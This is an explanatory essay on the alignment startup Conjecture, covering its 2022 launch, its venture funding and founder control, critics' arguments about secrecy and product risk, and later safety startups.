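# Conjecture's 2022 launch post and venture-funded startups for alignment research

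## What Conjecture announced in April 2022

Conjecture was a London company that set out to fund AI alignment research with investors' money and its own products. Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour founded the company, announced it in a post on 8 April 2022 and took questions in public that weekend. In March 2026 Leahy, its chief executive, announced that the company was coming to an end.

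Conjecture sought funding from venture capitalists, who buy shares in young companies in the hope of a large gain, while much of the alignment research of 2022 depended on donors. The founders thereby committed themselves to three claims: that they could take the money and keep control of the company, that they could sell AI products without advancing the frontier (the most capable models at a given time), and that product work would not crowd out research.

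### The field and its funders

To build a large neural network, a developer picks an objective, such as predicting the next word of a text, and an automatic procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers, often billions of them, until it scores well. The developer doesn't write the network's behaviour line by line. Many different networks could score equally well, and some might behave badly in situations that didn't come up in training. The worry is greatest for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do the whole range of human intellectual work, and for superintelligence, which would go well beyond that.

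Researchers in prosaic alignment expect people to build advanced AI with today's machine-learning methods, which makes experiments on today's models worth running. Conceptual alignment research relies more on argument. Two of its long-standing problems are inner alignment (whether the goals a network learns match the objective it was trained on) and deception (whether a network could behave well in training only because that serves some other goal).

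Most of the donors belonged to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out by evidence and argument how to do the most good. *AMA Conjecture, A New Alignment Startup* (adamShimi, 2022) opened the weekend's question session on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked websites where much of the field publishes and argues. The same few funders came up repeatedly there. Open Philanthropy was a large foundation, the Long-Term Future Fund made smaller grants, and the newest was the FTX Future Fund, which Sam Bankman-Fried had set up with money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Some AI companies also paid for their own safety groups. One of them, Anthropic, had already raised money from private investors, so Conjecture was not the first to fund alignment research with investors' money.

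### EleutherAI

The founders and early staff were mostly former members of EleutherAI, a volunteer group, along with a few independent researchers. EleutherAI dates its founding to July 2020, when Leahy, Black and Leo Gao opened a Discord server for people who wanted to replicate GPT-3 in the open. OpenAI had developed GPT-3, a large language model (a network that learns to continue text), but kept the model itself private. The volunteers released the Pile, a large collection of training text, at the end of 2020, and the models GPT-Neo and GPT-J in 2021. In February 2022 they released GPT-NeoX-20B, which had 20 billion parameters (adjustable internal numbers) and was for a time the largest open-source language model.

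So the founders knew how to train large models and had seen what work volunteers would and wouldn't do. In its retrospective on these years, EleutherAI admits that the GPT-NeoX-20B training run crashed more than once because everybody had forgotten to move saved copies of the model off storage that was filling up. Leahy and others concluded that people will not do boring work they dislike unless somebody pays them. Stella Biderman, who later reorganised the group as a non-profit, came to much the same view, noting that EleutherAI was teaching people skills worth hundreds of thousands of dollars a year and then asking them to work for nothing.

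Accounts differ on when Conjecture began. Conjecture's *a retrospective after 8 months of work* (2022) dates the start to March 2022, with three founders and five employees, and EleutherAI also puts the official launch in March. Others say late 2021. The two dates probably refer to different stages. Leahy said in the April question session that the company had been in the making for close to a year, and that the FTX Future Fund, which opened in February 2022, did not exist when the founders were starting out. The founders must therefore have been looking for money before March.

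### The launch post

Conjecture (2022) named seven backers, "among others": Nat Friedman, the former chief executive of GitHub; the investor Daniel Gross; Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe; Arthur Breitman, a co-founder of the Tezos blockchain; Andrej Karpathy, who led AI work at Tesla; and Bankman-Fried, who was also the source of competing charitable funding.

The founders gave two reasons for making Conjecture a for-profit company. The first was that they could raise more money quickly while staying free to expand the research. The second was that a company that appealed to many investors could choose those who supported its mission, and could then promise researchers several years of security to develop an idea. The founders also said they kept complete control. They did not say what the products would be, and Leahy told a questioner that weekend that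 they didn't know yet.

The research programme had three parts. The first was a new way of thinking about language models. Given the opening lines of an interview, a model like GPT-3 will write both the questions and the answers, and it seems odd to call either speaker "the model". Conjecture proposed treating such models as simulators, which run many different text-producing characters or processes ("simulacra"), rather than as agents with a goal. A researcher who accepts this asks different questions, such as which characters the model can run and what in the prompt produces them. The founders also hoped this view would help predict how language models change as they grow and how they would influence the development of AGI.

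The second part was mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside a neural network. Chris Olah, a pioneer of the subject, had traced circuits, which are small groups of connected neurons that carry out one recognisable step. Conjecture wanted less of that and more work whose findings would apply to models with many billions of parameters. The post suggested finding and editing the place where a model stores a fact, training a language model to label the neurons of another network, and studying the general procedure a model uses to learn a new task from examples in its prompt. Conjecture intended to use the results as tools for implementing alignment proposals.

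The third part was the history and philosophy of alignment. Conjecture planned to map the existing approaches, translate between them, and revisit ideas that people had dropped too early. This was an unusual promise for a venture-funded start-up, and the work would not obviously lead to a product. When a commenter asked how the research and the business would interact, Leahy said the company did no conceptual research with products in mind, but that good enough research would produce useful by-products.

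Conjecture planned to publish mainly on the Alignment Forum, with non-disclosure as the default. Staff would review every piece for infohazards (true information that could cause harm if it spread, here mainly ideas that would make AI more capable) before sharing it outside the company. Readers who knew the founders from EleutherAI noticed the change. Leahy replied that EleutherAI had never released everything either, and that Conjecture would decide case by case whether to release its own models.

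The company also planned to host conceptual researchers who had outside funding, and to run an incubator for new ones. Adam Shimi, until then an independent researcher, would manage both. Shimi wrote in his own thread that the incubator would select for initiative and for interest in neglected lines of evidence. He said experience in alignment might even count against an applicant if it came with fixed ideas about how to divide the problem. Leahy promised that the incubator would have nothing to do with the for-profit side and that its researchers could work on whatever the alignment community would find useful.

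### Its neighbours, and why the founders did not join them

Conjecture called itself closest in spirit to Redwood Research, a non-profit in the San Francisco Bay Area that also worked on prosaic alignment. Like Anthropic, it was interested in mechanistic interpretability and believed in the scaling hypothesis, roughly the view that larger models with more data and computing power will keep gaining general abilities. It emphasized conceptual work more than Anthropic did. The founders also expected AGI soon and thought the first AGI would probably come from modern machine learning.

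Ethan Perez, an AI safety researcher, asked how Conjecture differed from Redwood. Leahy replied that Conjecture's agenda was riskier and more varied, and that it would train its own large models, while Redwood, as far as Leahy knew, used models that others had released. Conjecture had three reasons to train its own. Control over training allows cleaner experiments, for example on whether an alignment technique still works as models get bigger. Some properties may appear only in models close to the state of the art, most of which were private. Such models would also make for better products.

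Perez also asked why the founders had started an organisation at all, when other groups already had the computers and engineering that large models require. Perez added that splitting the field into many organisations makes it harder for researchers to talk to each other, especially if one keeps its work private by default. Leahy answered that the founders' agenda was distinct enough that joining anyone else would have meant compromises, and that an existing lab would not give newcomers a team to pursue "our new frames for GPT". He said they had done the engineering before at EleutherAI and did not expect it to take too much time.

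That is a fair reply on the engineering, since it came from people who had released a 20-billion-parameter model two months earlier. On communication, Leahy mostly expressed goodwill. He said that the safety organisations the founders had spoken to all wanted closer contact and that Conjecture was reaching out to them, but he did not address Perez's point about secrecy.

### The hiring pitch

In its launch post, Conjecture was looking first for engineers. It wanted infrastructure specialists with supercomputing experience and one or two web developers, preferably with a background in data visualisation. It also invited applications from anyone who had built, served or tuned large machine-learning models, or who had done interesting alignment theory. It said pay would be competitive with "FAANG" (Facebook, Amazon, Apple, Netflix and Google). People could apply by submitting Alignment Forum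 posts.

The jobs were in London. Perez pointed out that similar organisations were inflexible about location. Leahy said that Conjecture preferred people to work in person but did not insist on it. His reason was that people working together could argue over a research proposal at any moment. The company had a temporary office in Southwark and hoped to become a centre for AGI safety in Europe.

A group that has to pay for a supercomputer, and pay Google-level salaries to people who can run it, needs a lot of money before it has produced anything.

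### The funding argument

Leahy never set out the whole case for venture capital in one place. Put together from several answers in adamShimi's thread, it goes like this:

1. Time is short. With longer timelines to AGI, and with more demanding investors, the founders might well have chosen another route.
2. Grants were too small and came with too many conditions. The existing donors were good at small and medium grants, but they set more hurdles and attached more strings than the venture capitalists the founders had met.
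3. Conjecture needed an investment of about eight digits, which is to say at least ten million dollars, as soon as possible. Donors did not generally give that much, least of all to an unproven team with unusual research ideas.
4. Products would not take people away from research. Separate teams, largely independent of the machine-learning engineers, could build software for customers to rent over the internet, running on Conjecture's internal models.
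5. The company should become able to absorb far more. Within five years it should be able to take a billion dollars and turn it, reliably and repeatedly, into many teams of 3–10 people, each pursuing its own research bet.

Venture capital, Leahy concluded, was the likeliest way to reach that scale fast with the most control left to the founders.

Perez doubted the second and third premises, asking why Conjecture should bother with products or with investors from outside effective altruism when donor money seemed abundant, with FTX as the obvious example. Leahy agreed that donors' habits seemed to be changing lately, but said the founders had needed the money earlier. Elsewhere in the thread, a donor offered between $100,000 and $1 million for AI safety work, and Leahy asked to continue in private. Even the top of that range is only a tenth of $10 million, the smallest eight-digit sum.

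Leahy also said that the argument depended on circumstances, and that the strategy would change if Open Philanthropy and FTX contracted Conjecture for $200 million a year of alignment work. Over five years, that would come to a billion dollars, the figure in the fifth premise. So the founders chose investors because they thought donors would not provide the money they wanted by the date they wanted it, rather than out of any attachment to markets.

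Perez also objected that profitable products would speed up competition between AI developers, and that products take a great deal of work to build and maintain. Leahy answered the second objection with the fourth premise, which the founders regarded as their basic thesis as a start-up: products would bring in far more for research than they took away from it. Leahy expected them to be easy, with economic opportunities "falling from the sky like candy". But only the software on top would be separate. Researchers and product teams would share the underlying models and infrastructure, and better products were one of the three reasons Leahy had given for training those models. When another commenter asked what share of the staff would work on products and what share on safety, Leahy said that the two would not compete, and gave no figure.

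The fifth premise is the weakest. If one person costs $500,000 a year, including computing, a billion dollars covers 2,000 people for a year, or between 200 and 670 teams of the size Leahy had in mind. Conjecture had eight people. Leahy expected a shortage of talent to hold the company back far more than anything else, and said it was working hard on ways to find and train researchers. But if talent is the main constraint, raising the billion is easier than finding the people to employ with it, and the case for venture capital depends on how well the hiring and the incubator work.

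The founders did not follow their own argument very closely. Conjecture reported that by November 2022 they had prioritized the established alignment donors when raising funds, and had found this much slower than expected. They had also spent months making their research easier for those donors to read. They now thought they should have started on products sooner and put more effort into raising venture capital.

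## Whether founders can take venture capital and keep control

Founders control a company when they have enough votes and board power that investors cannot overrule them. Leahy wrote in replies under the launch post that Conjecture's founders had a supermajority of the voting shares and full control of the board, and meant to keep both for as long as possible, preferably forever. He said they had told their investors that this would still apply if the company went public.

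Leahy held the only seat on the board. He also had three votes, which would matter if the founders enlarged the board. He could then outvote two directors nominated by investors, or tie with three, but on a board of five or more the other directors could outvote him.

In the question session that adamShimi opened, Evan R. Murphy asked how long the investors would wait for a profit. Leahy gave no date, but said the company would spend its first few months on infrastructure and models, then try out several prototypes and develop the most popular. He said the investors wanted "progress" more than profitability and, with AI moving so fast, would think it unwise to settle on a main product yet. That may well be right, but most investors in young companies would say the same. They can do without early profits as long as the company has shown some growth by the time it asks for more money.

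Another commenter, Chinese Room, asked what would keep Conjecture on humanity's side if it were the first to build an aligned AGI. Leahy replied that people have no reliable way to guarantee this to each other and that most attempts are "security theater". He could only point to his record and pledge to remain in control of the company. A third commenter, Ofer, asked whether Leahy meant the pledge literally, whether the other founders would make it too if a majority depended on their votes, and whether Leahy could hand full control to a successor. Ofer gave the example of Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, whose shares in its parent company Alphabet carry ten votes each but seem hard to pass on with all ten votes. Leahy didn't answer. Control of Conjecture depended on its three founders continuing to agree.

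### Lawsuits and the next round

Investors without a majority can still go to court, and they can decline to put in more money.

A commenter under the launch post asked whether shareholders could sue if Conjecture acted against their financial interests. Leahy's reply covered votes and board seats but not lawsuits. If Conjecture was an English company, as London start-ups usually are, the answer depends mostly on the Companies Act 2006. Section 172 requires directors to do what they consider, in good faith, most likely to make the company succeed for the benefit of its shareholders as a whole. Directors owe this duty to the company, so an aggrieved shareholder needs a court's permission to sue on the company's behalf. English judges are reluctant to second-guess honest business decisions, so a director who paid for research that might be useful later would be fairly safe.

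A director who turned down profitable work only for the sake of the world would have a weaker legal defense. But section 172 allows a company to adopt purposes other than its shareholders' benefit, and a founder who expects this conflict can write such a purpose into the company's articles (its constitution). Shareholders can also petition a court under section 994, arguing that the people in charge are running the company in a way that unfairly harms them. If they win, the judge will often order the majority to buy their shares. What the founders told investors at the outset would matter a lot in such a case, so being candid about control also gave Conjecture some legal protection.

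Refusing the next round of money requires no votes and no lawyer. For illustration, take a company with $10 million in the bank and 22 employees, and assume that each costs $250,000 a year:

- yearly cost: 22 × $250,000 = $5.5 million
- time until the money runs out: $10 million ÷ $5.5 million = 1.8 years, or about 22 months

The cash and headcount are close to published figures for Conjecture, but the cost per person is an assumption. At $500,000 per person, which is more realistic for people who train large models, the money lasts 11 months. At the lower cost, the company would need about $2.2 million a year from customers to make the money last three years. The founder's share of the votes does not change how long the money lasts. Because a funding round can take months to arrange, the founder has to start thinking about what the next investors want well before the money runs out.

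Each new funding round also reduces the founders' share of the votes. Suppose the founders begin with two-thirds of the shares, each share carries one vote, and every round gives new investors a fifth of the enlarged company. The founders have 53% of the votes after one round and 43% after two. To keep a majority after the second round, they need shares with extra votes. If each of their shares carried ten votes and every other share carried one, their 43% of the shares would give them 88% of the votes. A company with many eager investors can insist on this arrangement, but investors probably won't have to accept it if the company has only four months of money left.

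### The Omega critique

In June 2023 two anonymous critics, posting together as Omega, published *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*, which argued, among other things, that Conjecture had no clear plan for reconciling profit with safety. One was a technical AI safety researcher with more than four years' experience, and the other was a non-technical member of the effective altruism community. Conjecture was the second subject in their series on well-funded safety organisations, after Redwood Research. They said signing their names would be professionally unwise, and they warned readers not to assume they were unbiased or had nothing to gain.

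Omega drew on public posts, their conversations with Conjecture staff and other researchers, and sources who asked for confidentiality. They sent a draft to Conjecture and a few experienced alignment researchers before publishing. In the days after publication, they revised the text and dated the changes. They softened their advice against working at Conjecture to a general preference for most other AI safety organisations, and added a note encouraging readers to talk to other people and draw their own conclusions.

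Conjecture's executives called the draft "a hit piece, whether intentional or not" and declined to answer it point by point. They objected that it contained inaccuracies, attacked strategies the company had already dropped, and relied on private conversations described too vaguely to answer properly. They also thought that strategic disagreements between Conjecture and AI safety circles in the San Francisco Bay Area had turned into attacks on the company's reputation. They offered to discuss any part of their strategy or debate it in public, but Omega said they did not have the capacity for a public debate.

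The two sides also disagreed about where the material came from. The executives said most of it came from confidential discussions in August 2022 between Conjecture, the FTX Future Fund team and about 15 regrantors (people the fund had given a budget for making grants). They said that either someone had leaked those discussions or one of the critics had taken part in them. Omega denied this and said over 90% of the material was public information or their own opinions. They removed one reference to Conjecture's early research priorities and some figures on its growth plans, which they thought the company might have been referring to. Conjecture said it would gladly publish the whole exchange if the other participants consented, and Omega encouraged it to share its past plans.

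Outsiders can't settle that dispute, but it affects how much weight to put on different parts of the critique. Readers can check Omega's reasoning about investors' incentives themselves, whereas they have to take the allegations about private meetings on trust.

### What the investors knew

Omega reasoned that a company which wants to keep growing on investors' money has to show results that impress investors, and usually has to give them voting shares and often board seats. Many of Conjecture's backers, as far as Omega knew, had little interest in alignment. To raise more, Conjecture would therefore have to find a route to profit, whatever its founders preferred. (Omega feared that the route would lead to larger models and a faster race between AI developers.)

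Omega understood that venture capitalists held around a third of the company and the founders a majority of the votes. Changing an English company's articles of association takes 75% of the votes cast, so if each share carried one vote, the investors acting together could have blocked any change. Leahy gave no figure for his "supermajority". It may have been larger than Omega's account implies, or the investors' shares may have carried fewer votes.

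The more serious allegation was that Conjecture told different funders different things. Omega reported that an experienced AI safety researcher remembered Leahy saying he would tell investors the company was very interested in products, when its main focus was safety. In the comments, Omega added that several sources, who had spoken to investors or to Conjecture leaders involved in the negotiations, said the company emphasized products far more to venture capitalists than to effective altruists. Conjecture's general complaint about obscured private conversations applies especially here, because its executives could hardly rebut an unnamed person's memory of an undated remark.

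Marius Hobbhahn, an alignment researcher with no stake in the company, sided with Conjecture on this point. He had not spoken to the investors but had asked current and former staff. He believed that Leahy had been very direct about wanting to reduce the risk of catastrophe, and that every investor understood what they were investing in. He also pointed out that people who invest their own money often do so partly out of conviction, unlike the managers of a venture fund. All seven investors named in the launch post were individuals, which gives his argument some support.

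Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, was not persuaded. He wrote that it was extremely reasonable to start by assuming that venture capitalists want profit. If staff remembered the pitch differently from Omega's sources, he thought somebody was probably wrong, and he saw no strong reason to think it was Omega. Hobbhahn accepted the starting assumption but said he couldn't tell who was right. Shah later called both positions reasonable.

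Omega then narrowed the claim to say that the pitch left investors with the impression of a company mainly about products. They were not accusing Conjecture of hiding its alignment plans, which would have been difficult given how publicly it had announced them. With this narrower claim, the two accounts are nearly compatible, because an investor can know that the founders worry about AI catastrophe, sympathise, and still expect a software business. The difference would only become apparent when the founders had to choose between addressing that worry and building the business, and by then the investors would be deciding whether to pay for another year.

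In their reply, Conjecture's executives wrote that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic were building superintelligence because they wanted to, and that investors' demands had little to do with it. If so, founders' aims matter more than their funders', and founder control is worth protecting. But those companies are poor evidence about Conjecture's situation, because their leaders and investors both wanted more capable models and so had little to disagree about. Conjecture, by contrast, was asking investors to pay for research that its founders would pursue even if it never earned anything.

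### Raising money after the launch

Omega estimated that Conjecture received roughly $10 million in 2022, mostly as commercial investment. Elsewhere they wrote that its last round raised at least $10 million. They knew of no later rounds but thought there might have been some. Either figure matches the eight-digit sum the founders had sought.

One of the named backers was Sam Bankman-Fried, whose exchange, FTX, went bankrupt in November 2022. The staff of the FTX Future Fund resigned the same week, so Conjecture lost both an investor and a possible donor. It had been discussing its plans with the fund's team and regrantors only three months before. The founders had wanted investors who supported their mission, and Bankman-Fried was probably as committed to it, at least in public, as anyone on the list. When an investor goes bankrupt, its shares can also pass to creditors, who want their money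 back and have no particular interest in alignment.

Conjecture also tried to raise a Series B, a later and usually larger round, from investors sympathetic to effective altruism. This would have let the company concentrate on alignment research. According to Omega, the round largely failed, so Conjecture turned back towards venture capital. When the prominent effective altruism funders did give money, they gave far less than Conjecture had asked for. The company had grown from four employees in late 2021 to at least 22, but its growth slowed in 2023, which Omega understood to be mainly because of a shortage of money.

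Conjecture admitted that donors were slower than expected, which fits this account, although the company never confirmed the details. Omega did not object to the donors' caution and advised that any future effective altruism money should depend on a change in the company's governance. The founders' complete control was meant to protect the research from investors, but critics came to cite it as a reason for donors to stay away.

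### A board that takes over later

Omega suggested "springing governance", in which the founders would run the company as before until some trigger, such as signs that AGI was close or total investment above a set amount. A board of outside advisers would then take over the voting power, while the founders and investors kept the financial value of their shares. Omega thought Conjecture's ordinary corporate structure was worse than OpenAI's or Anthropic's. At OpenAI, a non-profit controlled the business and investors' profits were capped. Anthropic was a public benefit corporation, an American legal form whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns, and it reportedly had a committee of outsiders who could override the make-up of its board.

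This would address a problem that founder control leaves open. Leahy's votes protected Conjecture from its investors, but he could still change his own mind about its mission. Omega thought Conjecture's infohazard policy made this problem more pressing, because it divided staff into separate projects and let only the chief executive see all of them. Employees can't object to work they don't know about. Chinese Room had raised much the same worry a year earlier, expressing great confidence in Leahy as he was in 2022 but much less in how he might behave after decades with an AGI at his disposal.

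A commenter on LessWrong thought the comparison with OpenAI absurd and doubted that changing the board at a certain valuation would make any company more robust. That doubt gained some support five months later, in November 2023, when OpenAI's non-profit board, which had complete formal authority, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft had no seat on the board, but it supplied the money and the computers, and it offered jobs to Altman and any staff who wanted to follow him. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave. Altman was back within a week, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board. A springing board at Conjecture would have had the same weakness if the company had come to depend on one large backer.

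### Later start-ups

Goodfire, a public benefit corporation in San Francisco, works on mechanistic interpretability. It raised $50 million in April 2025 from investors including venture capitalists and Anthropic, and another $150 million in February 2026. Conjecture, which had also worked on interpretability, never raised money on that scale. Goodfire's legal form gives its directors some legal protection if they put its public purpose ahead of profit. It gives the public very little, because under Delaware law, which governs most such companies, only shareholders can sue to enforce that purpose.

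Coordinal Research tried to build a platform that would carry out AI safety experiments automatically. Its two founders spent much of early 2025 applying for grants and got none. They then received $125,000 from a single funder and set up an ordinary Delaware corporation, with each founder owning half. The money came through a SAFE, which gives an investor shares at a later date and normally no votes until then, so on paper the founders had the kind of full control Leahy wanted.

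It didn't help them much. More than half the money went on computing and contractors, and the rest would have covered two Bay Area salaries for at most six months. The founders parted amicably in October 2025, though separating their equal stakes took some time. The one who stayed found a new partner, parted from him in January 2026, and asked Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) for $1 million. Coefficient Giving declined in April, citing a lack of research experience, and the founder began winding the company down.

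That founder had also attended an accelerator, a short training programme for start-ups, with other people trying to build AI safety companies. They all learned there that investors would mostly fund security software that sits between a customer and an AI model. A founder who wanted to do something else could still have to rely on grants, even with full voting control of the company.

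## Whether a company can sell AI products without speeding up AI

In the launch post, Conjecture promised to train and study state-of-the-art models without pushing the frontier of AI capabilities. Leahy told a commenter on the post that the company wouldn't need to push the frontier to make a profit. In adamShimi's thread, he argued that existing models could already do far more than anyone had turned into products. He said Conjecture would compete at finding and testing product ideas, which many other companies could also do without getting in each other's way. The founders also planned to ask outside researchers about a product's risks before releasing it.

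Leahy thought "keeping up with the pace" of progress would be more than enough for new products. But a company that stays a fixed distance behind a moving frontier still has to train a bigger model every year. Suppose its largest training run costs $1 million in the first year and the cost triples annually. Over three years, it would spend $1 million + $3 million + $9 million = $13 million, more than Conjecture raised in 2022.

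In the thread's highest-voted question, Ofer noted that Conjecture's website called it "an artificial general intelligence company" and promised to avoid dangerous race dynamics. Race dynamics are the pressure on AI developers to move faster and take less care because rivals are close. Ofer asked how a new AGI company would avoid adding to this pressure, and how it would prove to other AGI companies that it wasn't competing with them.

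Leahy conceded that the website was "overzealous" and said the company would change it. He wrote that Conjecture took AGI seriously but did not aim to bring it about sooner. He admitted that the founders had no concrete proposal for proving this and knew of no easy way to do so. They could state their position publicly, act consistently with it where people could observe them, and listen to better ideas, though nobody in the thread suggested any.

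This kind of signal is useful only if a company that was racing would lose something by sending it. Conjecture could, for example, have published the computing power used in its largest training run and let an outsider check the bills. But its policy was non-disclosure by default, so rivals would not have much to observe.

Leahy didn't think profitable products had to speed up the race, as Perez feared, because competition on capabilities was steep and Conjecture had no interest in joining it. His answer covers what Conjecture would do, but not how others would react if it succeeded. A company in its position could speed up AI by training a frontier model, leaking research ideas, showing investors that AI is profitable, or inventing a product that a rival with a better model then copies.

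### Training a frontier model

In their November retrospective, *Conjecture*, Leahy, Black and colleagues (2022) repeated the promise in slightly different words, saying the company would not build models "beyond" the state of the art for its products. Under that wording, the company could still match the state of the art, which would also put pressure on the leading AI developers.

No public record shows that Conjecture ever trained or released a frontier model. The lack of a release is weak evidence that it never trained one, since the company kept its models private by default. Its finances are better evidence. Sam Altman said in 2023 that training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million, about ten times what Conjecture raised in 2022. Even GPT-NeoX-20B, which Leahy and Black had worked on at EleutherAI with donated computing, had only about a ninth as many parameters as GPT-3. Conjecture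 did build software for running large models, and it believed parts of that software were better than what many large industry labs had.

So Conjecture very probably kept this part of the promise. But it never had enough money to train such a model, so nobody learned whether the founders would have held back if they could have.

### Leaking research ideas

Leahy thought serious alignment work would almost certainly turn up ideas for making AI more capable. Models are less useful when they don't do what people want, so partly solving alignment can also make them more powerful. Interpretability research might also reveal how to train a network more efficiently.

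Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy*, published in July 2022, aimed to restrict only information that could speed up AGI, such as code, techniques or theories for training networks faster. It also barred staff from revealing to outsiders that Conjecture was using, or wanted to use, a published technique for this purpose, because that would draw attention to the technique.

The case for secrecy inside the company was arithmetical. If each person has a 95% chance of keeping all the secrets, the chance that 30 people all do so is 0.95 multiplied by itself 30 times, or 21%. With five people it is 77%. (This assumes that one person's leak doesn't make another's more likely.) Conjecture therefore sorted its projects into three levels:

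- **Secret:** only individuals on a written list may know about the project.
- **Private:** certain groups may know, for example everyone at Conjecture, or Conjecture and Redwood.
- **Public:** anyone may know.

When a project began, its leader and Leahy, the company's "infohazard coordinator", chose its level of secrecy together. Leahy had access to every secret and private project. Anyone could ask for a project to be secret, and Leahy had to justify a refusal. Technical or conceptual work that could "conceivably" advance capabilities was supposed to start out secret.

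To bring someone into a secret project, a member had to speak to the project leader and then tell the other members, any of whom could object. Leahy settled objections, and could veto a newcomer whom everyone else had accepted. People on secret projects could tell colleagues that they were on one, but nothing more.

Relaxing the rules was harder. Moving a project from secret to private required the agreement of all its members and Leahy. Making it public required the agreement of all the members and the approval of a strong majority of trusted outsiders. Conjecture was considering Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, two well-known alignment researchers, among others as outsiders, but had not yet confirmed anyone. One reader noticed that the more people knew a secret, the more people had to agree before the rules on it could be relaxed.

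Conjecture would immediately dismiss anyone who deliberately leaked information, including senior staff, but promised leniency for honest mistakes. Leahy would decide whether a leak was deliberate, or Alfour would if Leahy was the suspect. The whole staff was to review the policy every quarter.

One commenter, who worked at Lightcone, the organisation behind LessWrong, worried that Leahy would have nobody to discuss strategy with, because nobody else would know everything. The commenter also worried that he would become a bottleneck if he was slow to answer requests. They recommended that two people know all the secrets, and suggested deadlines for the coordinator's replies.

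Omega objected that the secrecy policy was internal and that, as far as they knew, Leahy or a majority of the owners could overturn it. They also noted that it is hard to object to projects one can't see. They doubted that the policy would survive commercial pressure, and cited Leahy's changes of mind about releasing models. In 2019, as a student, he planned to release his partial copy of GPT-2, but others persuaded him to wait, and he released the full version a week after OpenAI released its own. By 2021 he was arguing that releasing large models would help alignment, and in 2022 his company adopted one of the strictest secrecy policies in the field. Conjecture's executives complained that the critics had presented a nuanced judgement about small open models as rashness.

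I'd not hold the changes themselves against Leahy, since the largest models grew more than a hundredfold over those years.

 But they are a good reason not to treat the policy as a permanent commitment.

In *Strong Infohazard Norms Lead To Predictable Failure Modes* (2023), Beren, who had worked at Conjecture, criticised such policies more generally, without naming any organisation. Beren argued that people claim too often to have ideas too dangerous to share, because the claim brings them status and nobody can check it. Beren had repeatedly heard about "super infohazardous" ideas that turned out to have been in the published literature for years, with mixed results. The essay also warned that leaders can abuse secrecy to deflect questions about a decision, by citing reasons too dangerous to reveal, or to stop employees from discussing bad behaviour with each other.

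Beren would call an idea an infohazard only with strong evidence that it substantially advances capabilities, works on real systems at scale, isn't already known in the field, and has no particular value for safety. Conjecture required only that the idea could conceivably advance capabilities. Beren's tests could miss an idea that advances capabilities only when someone combines it with another, but Conjecture's default could keep a lot of harmless work secret. In the April thread, Charlie Steiner asked why the company expected today's interpretability tools to work on more general systems. Leahy said that the explanation might be infohazardous and that he would submit it for internal review. Another reader later asked what the review had concluded, and got no reply.

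Secrecy was certain to hurt a young company that needed criticism, and its benefit depended on the company having a powerful idea that the large labs had missed. The policy also did little to slow anyone else down. By November 2022, Leahy and colleagues knew of only one other organisation that had adopted a similar policy, and it had done so privately.

### Showing investors that AI pays

By then Conjecture was building product demos under a separate brand, Lemma Labs. Ben Pace, who helped run LessWrong, replied to the retrospective that publishing products sounded "potentially like the beginning of the end", though he wasn't sure. He thought nobody should add to the hype about AI or prove how profitable it could be. If there was an ethical way to sell products, he thought it might be to sell something the company didn't market as machine learning, in a small market without competitors, and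 to earn only as much as the research needed. Pace admitted that he didn't know what he would do in Conjecture's place if rich donors wouldn't pay.

Pace's advice is hard to combine with the founders' plans. They wanted to be able to spend a billion dollars on alignment within five years, and a small, inconspicuous product would not earn that much. To raise it from venture capitalists instead, they would have had to show that AI was a very good investment, which he wanted them to avoid. A separate brand would not have helped much, because investors would still have known what they were investing in.

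OpenAI released ChatGPT a week after Pace's comment. After that, investors no longer needed Conjecture to show them that language models could make money, so whatever the company added to the hype was probably negligible.

### Being copied by a rival with a better model

Omega described how a successful product could draw Conjecture into the race even if the founders didn't want to join it. A competitor could copy the product and build it on a stronger model rented from a company like OpenAI. Conjecture would then have to train its own state-of-the-art model, or rent one and so help fund a frontier developer.

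Conjecture's first product, Verbalize, was released in early 2023 and turned recorded speech into text. Omega found it easy to use but no more powerful than free models such as OpenAI's Whisper, although they knew of no detailed comparison. Otter.ai, Fireflies.ai and Gong already sold similar services.

Because anyone could use Whisper, Conjecture could not charge much for accuracy alone. It had to make transcription more convenient, and a competitor could copy that too. If the competitor then used a stronger language model to summarise meetings and answer questions about them, Conjecture would have four options:

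1. Train a better model itself. A better speech model would not do much to hasten AGI, but a better general language model might.
2. Rent a model from a frontier developer.
3. Use a free model and accept a smaller share of the market.
4. Give up the product.

Omega leaves out the last two, which would keep the promise but not pay for much research. Renting a model would also have done little harm at this scale. At an assumed price of $10 a month, Verbalize would need about 18,000 subscribers to bring in $2.2 million a year. If Conjecture spent a tenth of that on renting, the supplier would get $220,000, which would be trivial for OpenAI. The danger grows with the product's success, but when Omega wrote, they didn't think Verbalize had succeeded commercially.

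They acknowledged that Conjecture might have better products in mind, perhaps ones that were hard to copy and that its own models could support. They invited the company to share its plans, but the executives' reply didn't describe any.

### Stability AI and the argument over who drives the race

Omega's main precedent was EleutherAI, which they thought had done more for capabilities than for safety under Leahy. They called it pivotal in the creation of Stability AI, which raised $100 million and became known for the image generator Stable Diffusion. They said Stability's founder, Emad Mostaque, was active on EleutherAI's Discord server and recruited much of his first team there. Mostaque said in 2023 that EleutherAI had "basically split into two", with the capabilities people at Stability and the alignment people at Conjecture. Omega also reported that several people in AI safety, including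 Dan Hendrycks, had privately warned Leahy that an open-source collective would be hard to control.

The precedent is weaker evidence about Conjecture's products than it seems, because EleutherAI was an open volunteer group and Stability drew on its people and public work, whereas Conjecture had employees, non-disclosure agreements and private models. EleutherAI also played a limited part in Stable Diffusion, since researchers in Munich and at the company Runway did most of the technical work. Omega acknowledged that safety researchers had made good use of EleutherAI's models. The episode does support a narrower worry, that Leahy had underestimated what other people would do with something he helped to start.

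Conjecture's executives didn't discuss Stability in their reply. They blamed the race on the large labs' own ambition, and cited a pitch to investors in which Anthropic predicted that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would get too far ahead for others to catch up. They wrote that anyone who wanted to slow the race should push for a ban on superintelligence and oppose the companies building it. They also noted that none of those companies' leaders had signed the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Leahy had signed it, but Conjecture had no system that the pause would have affected.

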